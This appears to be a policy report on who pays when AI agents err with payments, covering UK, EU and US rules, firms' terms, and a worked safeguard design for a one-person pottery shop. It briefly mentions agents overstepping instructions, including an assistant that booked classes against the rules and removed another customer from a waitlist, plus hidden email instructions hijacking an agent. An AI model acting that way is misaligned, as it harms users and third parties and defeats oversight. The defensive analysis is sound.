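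The agent may also choose the payment method. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents looking for lower fees may pay through new cryptocurrency systems, where federal protections may not apply and nobody has promised the extra cover card networks provide. A user who cares about refunds is better off restricting the agent to a credit card.

### British and European rules

British law protects one-person businesses better than American law does, because its payment regulations give micro-enterprises most of the rights consumers have. A bank must promptly refund an unauthorised payment. The customer bears at most £35 of the loss from a stolen card or login, unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The customer must report the payment without undue delay and within 13 months.

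A payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the way they had agreed with the bank. Suppose an owner tells an agent to spend up to £250 and it sends £2,400. The owner can say they never consented to that payment. The bank can reply that the agent completed the agreed steps, although the bank's record of those steps isn't necessarily enough to prove consent. If giving the agent the login broke the account's terms, the bank may also argue that the owner was grossly negligent.

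Britain's separate rules on authorised push payment fraud require banks to repay most deceived consumers and micro-enterprises up to £85,000. An owner fooled by a forged invoice would probably have a claim, but if only the agent was fooled, the bank might argue that nobody had deceived the customer.

EU law also relies on consent and generally limits the customer's share of the loss to €50, but countries can choose whether to give micro-enterprises the same protection as consumers. In November 2025, EU legislators agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation, which doesn't apply yet. One of its main additions is a refund for consumers deceived by someone posing as their bank. That refund wouldn't cover an agent buying the wrong item, so the outcome would still depend on what the user had consented to.

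In any country, a user needs evidence of the instructions they gave the agent. Mondaq's *Who Said ‘Buy’?* argues that the hard part of future disputes may be proving what the user authorised. A signed purchase mandate would prove this much better than a half-remembered voice request.

### American Express's promise

On 14 April 2026, American Express announced that it would protect cardholders from charges caused by the errors of registered agents, and called this an industry first. The promise would help with honest mistakes, where the law offers the least protection. Under the terms, the agent must send the company a purchase instruction that the cardholder has approved, and the cardholder must first try to return the purchase where possible. The company would then cover the price and other reasonable charges that result directly from the error.

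The terms would apply to purchases roughly as follows.

| What the agent does | Would the announced protection apply? |
|---|---|
| Buys size 9 shoes when the approved instruction said size 8 | Yes, once the user has tried to return them |
| Chooses badly after a request for a "really nice" present | Possibly not, because the request is subjective |
| Spends $2,000 because the user approved that limit by mistake | No, because the purchase matches the instruction |
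| Pays with a card number saved in the browser, without being registered | No |

According to Mușat (2026), in *American Express’s ACE Developer Kit*, American Express would treat a charge as fraud, not agent error, if an attacker took over the agent. The protection for agent errors also excludes cards issued outside the United States, and the company can change the terms at any time.

Nobody appears able to use the protection yet. The terms state that the company will offer it "in the future". In October 2026, ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) and etailment's *American Express* (2026) reported that the system for recording customers' instructions had no live integrations.

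American Express has commercial reasons for the offer. In *American Express releases tools to build AI payments* (2026), Kubinec reports that an executive expects agents to improve and confident customers to make more purchases on the company's cards. The same reasoning could persuade other card companies if claims cost little.

### Contracts that leave the loss with the user

Most other terms put the loss on the user. The brokerage Robinhood (2026) tells customers who connect an agent, "You assume all risk for orders placed by your AI agent". According to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, Robinhood limits that risk by keeping the agent's money in a separate account and offering spending limits and an off button.

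Robinhood's *Friday Agent Agreement*, for an agent still in testing, makes the customer responsible for every trade placed while approval prompts are off. This resembles Choice's waiver of dual control. But the agreement says the approval setting is unfinished and may not be available, so a customer could bear the risk of trading without approval prompts even if they never had the option to use them.

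Anthropic's consumer terms make users responsible for all actions its services take on their behalf. Loyal Agents, a project that compares AI companies' terms, notes that a business selling an agent built on another company's model can still accept duties that the model's maker refuses. A small provider could accept such duties to attract cautious customers.

Contracts matter most when the harm isn't a payment, because there is no bank to ask for a refund. Under Vercel's *Updates to legal terms June 2026* (2026), the web-hosting company's customers are bound by the actions of third-party tools they enable, including AI tools. If a freelancer's agent takes down a client's website, the client will seek compensation from the freelancer. An agent's messages can also cost its user money. Barnes Law's *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026) describes how a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada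 to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount. A shop owner whose agent wrongly promises customers a refund might face a similar claim.

Insurance may cover some of the loss. An owner should ask the insurer in writing whether the policy covers mistakes by their own agent, since a policy that covers theft by outsiders may not cover a payment made with the owner's login and permission. They should also ask whether the policy requires checks that the business can't perform, such as approval by a second employee.

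A New York state enforcement attorney has warned that terms of service might not fully protect an agent's maker from lawsuits, and that customters might bring product liability claims (Hill, *NY Enforcer Flags Product Liability Risk For AI Agent Makers*, 2026). But American courts often reject those claims when the harm is purely financial. Participants at the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium also doubted that many people would sue over small losses, given the legal costs and the arbitration clauses in most online terms.

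### Should the provider pay?

The same New York attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Having to reimburse customers gives providers a financial reason to prevent future mistakes, though it doesn't undo the original one. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that US senators made a similar argument when they proposed civil and criminal liability for AI makers and users. Their proposal mainly concerns agents that break into computer systems, so it wouldn't settle who pays when an agent buys the wrong shoes.

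Suppose an agent has a million users, and each year it makes a $500 mistake for one user in a thousand, for a total loss of $500,000. A better check would halve the mistakes and cost the provider $200,000 a year. If users bear the losses, the provider saves nothing directly by adding the check, and few customers will change provider over an average loss of 50 cents a year. If the provider bears the losses, the check saves it $250,000 a year, so it is worth buying.

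The main objection is that users who expect a refund will take less care. They might approve everything, stop reviewing their accounts or write vague instructions. In the example, the check leaves 500 mistakes a year. If carelessness raised that number to 600, losses of $300,000 plus the cost of the check would total $500,000, erasing the whole benefit. False claims would add to the provider's costs.

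It is hard to predict how much less careful users would be if their losses were covered. Many already take little care even though they bear the losses themselves, and half of Claude Code's command-line users had loosened its permission prompts. Coverage might still lead owners to stop doing weekly reviews, which catch mistakes that no provider can see. Making users pay the first $50 of each loss would preserve some of their incentive to be careful. Regulation E shows that lawmakers can accept the remaining risk, since it has long protected people who write their PIN on their card.

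Providers would also pass the cost on to users. In the example, the check and the refunds cost $450,000, or 45 cents a user, slightly less than the 50 cents each user previously lost on average. But careful users would subsidise careless ones, and people who only use an agent to search for products would pay for checks and refunds on other people's purchases.

A provider that has to pay may also make its agent less useful. It could have the agent ask for approval more often or refuse vague requests, or it could ban purchases altogether, as Anthropic does with its browser agent. A bank that had to pay for an agent's mistakes would have more reason to block agents, as JPMorgan does now.

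Britain's experience offers some support for making companies pay. After banks there had to reimburse most victims of authorised push payment fraud, losses fell most at the firms with the worst records. Those firms could improve their own fraud checks, but a bank that had to pay when an agent misread a request couldn't fix the agent.

Dividing losses by cause would make more sense. The agent's provider could pay when a purchase departs from a clear, recorded instruction, and the user could pay when the instruction was wrong. Losses from hijacked agents are harder to assign, because the provider, the bank and sometimes the user could each have stopped the attack. Any guarantee would also need a limit, because a provider that charges $20 a month can afford to replace a pair of shoes but could hardly cover every business that loses its database.

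## How would a one-person business combine these safeguards?

An owner usually bears the loss when an agent goes wrong, so most of the protection has to come from how she sets it up. Suppose Ruth runs an online pottery shop alone. Her agent issues small refunds, pays suppliers, emails customers and edits the shop's database, taking about 200 actions a week. All figures for her shop are invented.

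The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other government security agencies, advises organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Ruth also needs to know how long each action can wait, because she can't respond while she is asleep or packing parcels.

| Action | Times a week | Worst plausible harm | Can Ruth undo it? | How long can it wait? |
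|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund, £10 on average | 30 | Refunds on a month's orders, £6,000 | Rarely | A day |
| Supplier payment, £160 on average | 5, including 1 to a new account | £3,000 to a forger | Rarely | Several days |
| Customer email | 120 | One customer's details sent to all 4,000 | No | A few hours |
| Database edit | 45, including 5 deletions or bulk changes | Every order and address erased | Yes, from a copy | Usually a day |

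### Choosing safeguards for the shop

Ruth lets the agent issue refunds of up to £40 each and £100 in any 24 hours. Thirty £10 refunds a week average about £43 a day, so the agent rarely reaches the £100 limit. She issues larger refunds herself, about one a week, and reviews the agent's refunds every Monday. Having to approve each refund would annoy waiting customers, and the mistakes it prevented would mostly cost £10. The payment company sends refunds only to the card that paid for the order, so a thief would have to buy something before getting a refund.

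The agent pays suppliers from a separate account, which Ruth tops up to £1,000 after each Monday's review. Her bank holds any payment to a new or changed account number for 24 hours and sends a notice to her phone. Most bills can wait that long. The agent can't pay the £3,000 forged invoice because the account never holds that much, and Ruth pays genuine bills of that size herself.

Neither a money limit nor a backup helps with emails, so the mail service limits the agent to 30 recipients a day. An AI reviewer checks ordinary replies for other customers' details. Emails with attachments or several recipients, about four a week, wait for Ruth's approval. The AI reviewer probably won't notice if the agent promises a delivery date that the courier can't meet, so Ruth also reads a few replies on Mondays.

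When the agent edits a single database record, the software first saves the old version. For deletions and bulk changes, the agent works on a copy, and Ruth reads the differences before applying them. A backup service with its own login also copies the database every night and keeps each copy for 30 days.

Ruth could also divide the work. *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), from Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, IMDA, recommends using several agents with narrow roles rather than a single "all-powerful" one. If the agent that reads customers' emails has no access to the supplier account, instructions hidden in an email can't make it pay a forger.

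### Three set-ups compared

Ruth could instead approve every action herself, or leave every approval to an AI reviewer. Suppose that in both of these simpler set-ups she sets no limits and reads only her monthly bank statement. Suppose also that she takes two hours on average to answer the agent. Her business account holds £12,000.

| | Prompt for everything | AI reviewer alone | Layered design |
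|---|---|---|---|
| Interruptions a week | 200 | About 1 | 13 |
| Total delay to actions | 200 × 2 = 400 hours | 1 × 2 = 2 hours | 24 + (11 × 2) = 46 hours |
| Most money she could lose unnoticed | £12,000 | £12,000 | (7 × £100) + £1,000 = £1,700 |

The estimate for the AI reviewer uses the rates that Trębacz and colleagues reported, with 0.9% of actions refused and three in seven refusals ending in a question. At those rates, Ruth's 200 actions a week would lead to about 0.8 questions (200 × 0.009 × 3/7). Her customers may write vaguer requests than OpenAI's programmers do. At the 19.8% false-alarm rate that Ji and colleagues measured on ambiguous tasks, and the same share of refusals ending in a question, she would get about 17 questions a week.

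The layered design's 13 interruptions are one large refund, one held payment, four emails, one email that the reviewer blocked, five database changes and the Monday review. The held payment waits 24 hours, and the other 11 actions wait two hours each.

Nearly all of the difference in possible losses comes from the caps and the weekly review. If Ruth added those to the AI reviewer, she would have the same £1,700 limit with about three interruptions a week. The layered design's other ten interruptions protect against harm that the £1,700 doesn't include, and give her a chance to stop a forged invoice within the £1,000. Even with the layered design, the agent could send a bad email to 210 customers in a week.

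The layered design may not save Ruth time. Answering 200 prompts a week would take her 27 minutes if she spent eight seconds on each, as Yan's participants did. Twelve decisions at two minutes each, plus a 25-minute review, take 49 minutes. But the design lets her spend two minutes on each decision, which would take nearly seven hours a week with 200 prompts.

The next table matches each kind of safeguard to the second approver's work. Ruth uses most of them and could add a trusted person for the large bills she pays herself.

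| Safeguard | Part of a second approver's work it replaces | Main usability cost |
|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | Judgement about the agent's choices, but not the user's own | Frequent interruptions |
| AI reviewer | Some fresh judgement, mainly about dangerous or unrequested actions | Blocks some legitimate work |
| Trusted person | Fresh judgement, a separate login, usually no stake in the payment, and a record of consent | Waiting for a reply, and less privacy |
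| Hold | Time to reconsider | Late payments |
| Transaction limit | No judgement, but some of the protection of a separate login because it caps a thief's takings | Refused payments |
| Copies and undo | Time to reconsider, after the action | Restoring data without losing newer work |
| Later review | Fresh judgement and a check of the record, both late | Regular work that is easy to skip |
| Cancellation and refund rights | None, though they may recover money | Deadlines, forms and disputes |

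### When several safeguards fail together

Combining safeguards protects Ruth much less if one event can defeat several of them. Suppose she uses the same phone to receive the bank's alerts, cancel held payments and change her limits. If each of these safeguards failed independently for one bad payment in ten, all three would fail for one in 1,000. But a thief who unlocks the phone defeats all three at once. If that happens for one bad payment in 100, all three fail at least ten times as often.

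Ruth can spread the controls out. She could have alerts also sent to a tablet at home, and require a physical security key kept in a drawer for any change to a limit. She should write down the bank's emergency number somewhere other than her phone. A safeguard at the recipient's bank would also survive the theft. RBI noted in its April paper that a delay there could still work after someone had bypassed the payer's safeguards. However, it proposed a delay only at the payer's bank because that was easier to implement.

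Whitelists cause a slower failure. Ruth's hold applies to new accounts, but she might whitelist a payment service that many suppliers use. If the bank sees only the service's account number, payments to any new supplier through that service will skip the hold, including payments to a forger. Ruth should whitelist individual suppliers instead. Trębacz and colleagues found a similar mistake by a programmer, whose settings always allowed a command that starts another Codex agent with its safeguards off.

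Someone who pressures Ruth can get her to override every safeguard she controls. Suppose a caller claims to be from her payment company and says that 60 refunds have failed and that she must raise the cap before customers complain. If she believes the story, she may also dismiss the alert and release a held payment. Keeping each control on a different device would not prevent this, because the caller still has to persuade only her.

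The Monday review is another shared weakness because two of the money limits depend on it. If Ruth is ill and misses three reviews in a row, the agent can't take more than the £1,000 in the supplier account, since nobody tops it up. But the refund cap keeps renewing, so the agent could refund up to £2,800 over the 28 days. Her possible loss rises from £1,700 to £3,800. She could prevent this by having the payment company suspend the agent's refunds unless she confirms each review.

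### Make limits slower to loosen than to tighten

One remedy for both theft and pressure is to let Ruth tighten a safeguard immediately but make her wait a day to loosen it. Similarly, under RBI's April proposal for trusted persons, customers had to wait 24 hours to opt out but could rejoin at any time.

Suppose the caller persuades Ruth to raise the agent's refund cap from £100 to £2,000 at 6 p.m. on Friday, and an accomplice who has hijacked the agent starts sending refunds. Ruth realises what has happened at noon on Saturday.

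- If the new cap applied immediately, she could lose £2,000.
- If it takes effect after 24 hours, she can lose £100.

If Ruth doesn't realise until noon on Sunday, the delay helps less, reducing the possible loss from £4,000 to £2,100. The bank or payment company should therefore send a notice when someone requests the change and another shortly before it takes effect. She must be able to cancel the change in between, from a device that neither the thief nor the agent controls.

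The waiting period has to apply to every change that weakens protection. A thief could raise a cap, whitelist a payee, turn off alerts, replace Ruth's phone number or shorten how long backups are kept. A change to shorten the waiting period must also wait, because otherwise a thief would cut it to zero first.

The delay will sometimes inconvenience Ruth. Before a Christmas sale, she has to remember to raise the refund cap a day early. If a faulty glaze leads to 25 urgent refunds in one afternoon, she can issue them with her own login without changing the agent's cap. She might also tighten a limit by mistake and have to wait a day to restore it. The payment company could let her reverse an accidental reduction within an hour, but only back to the old limit.

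That exception shouldn't apply to a switch that stops all payments, because a thief with her phone could then turn payments back on. RBI asked in April whether customers should have to visit a branch to do so. A branch visit would be safer after a theft, but a sole trader who had pressed the switch by mistake might lose a day's trade.

### Official advice for people without staff

Much of the official guidance on agents supports Ruth's choices but is meant for organisations with more staff. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies wrote their guidance for government, critical infrastructure and industry. Ruth can follow their advice to keep the agent from writing to its own logs and to decide herself, rather than let the agent decide, which actions need approval. But she can't realistically run regular staged attacks on her shop or maintain an incident-response team. The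 agencies also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which arguably rules out the supplier payments.

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) suggests dividing responsibility among leaders, product teams, security teams and users, but Ruth fills all four roles. The framework also recommends checking whether human approvers are still paying attention. Ruth could measure how quickly she answers prompts and how often she refuses, but she has no colleagues whose decisions she could compare with her own. The framework also advises denying actions when the approver is unreachable, which suits her well if the action can wait.

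One of the framework's case studies resembles Ruth's design. The software company Dayos sorted its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles the safest 60% without an engineer, needs an engineer's approval for another 30% and isn't allowed to handle the riskiest 10%. Ruth's agent completes about 94% of its actions without her. But Dayos has a designated reviewer who audits the automated work and engineers who approve the harder cases. Ruth does both jobs and also wrote the agent's instructions.

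Advice for individuals is less demanding, but it omits some safeguards that Ruth needs. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026), about a popular open-source agent, has separate lists for individuals and organisations. The list for individuals includes approval checkpoints for high-stakes and irreversible actions but doesn't mention a second person. The two safeguards Ruth would miss are keeping attributable logs and testing whether the safeguards work, which appear only on the organisations' list. IMDA goes further and advises individuals not to use the open-source version of OpenClaw for financial transactions. To follow that advice, Ruth would have to issue refunds and pay suppliers herself, or use a better-protected agent.

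In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded to a report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse the change. The agency recommended that a human review, approve and monitor an agent's actions, particularly where they may affect other people, but when an individual runs the agent, that human is usually the same user who wants the class.

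Guidance for small firms is often written for businesses with at least a few employees. The Australian Signals Directorate, its New Zealand counterpart and an Australian small-business group have a guide to cloud-based AI, mostly chatbots and other cloud tools, in which they tell owners to train staff and control access by role. Ruth has no staff to train, but she can still give the agent a separate role with fewer permissions than her own. Greenberg reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to define people's responsibilities before connecting an agent to real systems. For Ruth, that mainly means deciding who can switch the agent off when she is ill.

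The Cyber Readiness Institute's *Smarter Automation, Safer Outcomes* (2026), an unofficial guide to agents for small and medium-sized businesses, recommends human approval before an agent emails a customer, moves money or deletes a file. In Ruth's shop, that would mean at least 155 prompts a week, nearly as many as if the agent asked before every action.

Small developers also had little say in a US consultation on agent security. The Technology Policy Institute (2026) found that only one respondent to NIST, ACT (the App Association), directly warned that guidance based on very large companies could shut out small developers. The institute takes the concern seriously but doesn't think it is a major problem yet, because many kinds of firms build parts of agent systems.

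NIST has drafted cybersecurity guidance for people like Ruth. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes Draft Cybersecurity Guidance for Small Businesses With No Employees*, the draft covers sole proprietors, independent contractors and freelancers. NIST also wrote it for the consultants that many small businesses rely on. A consultant could set up Ruth's separate logins and test her backups once, even if she can't afford one to approve payments every week.

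NIST is also adapting its security controls for AI, including a planned set for single agents. As of 20 October 2026, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* listed a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, but no draft for agents.
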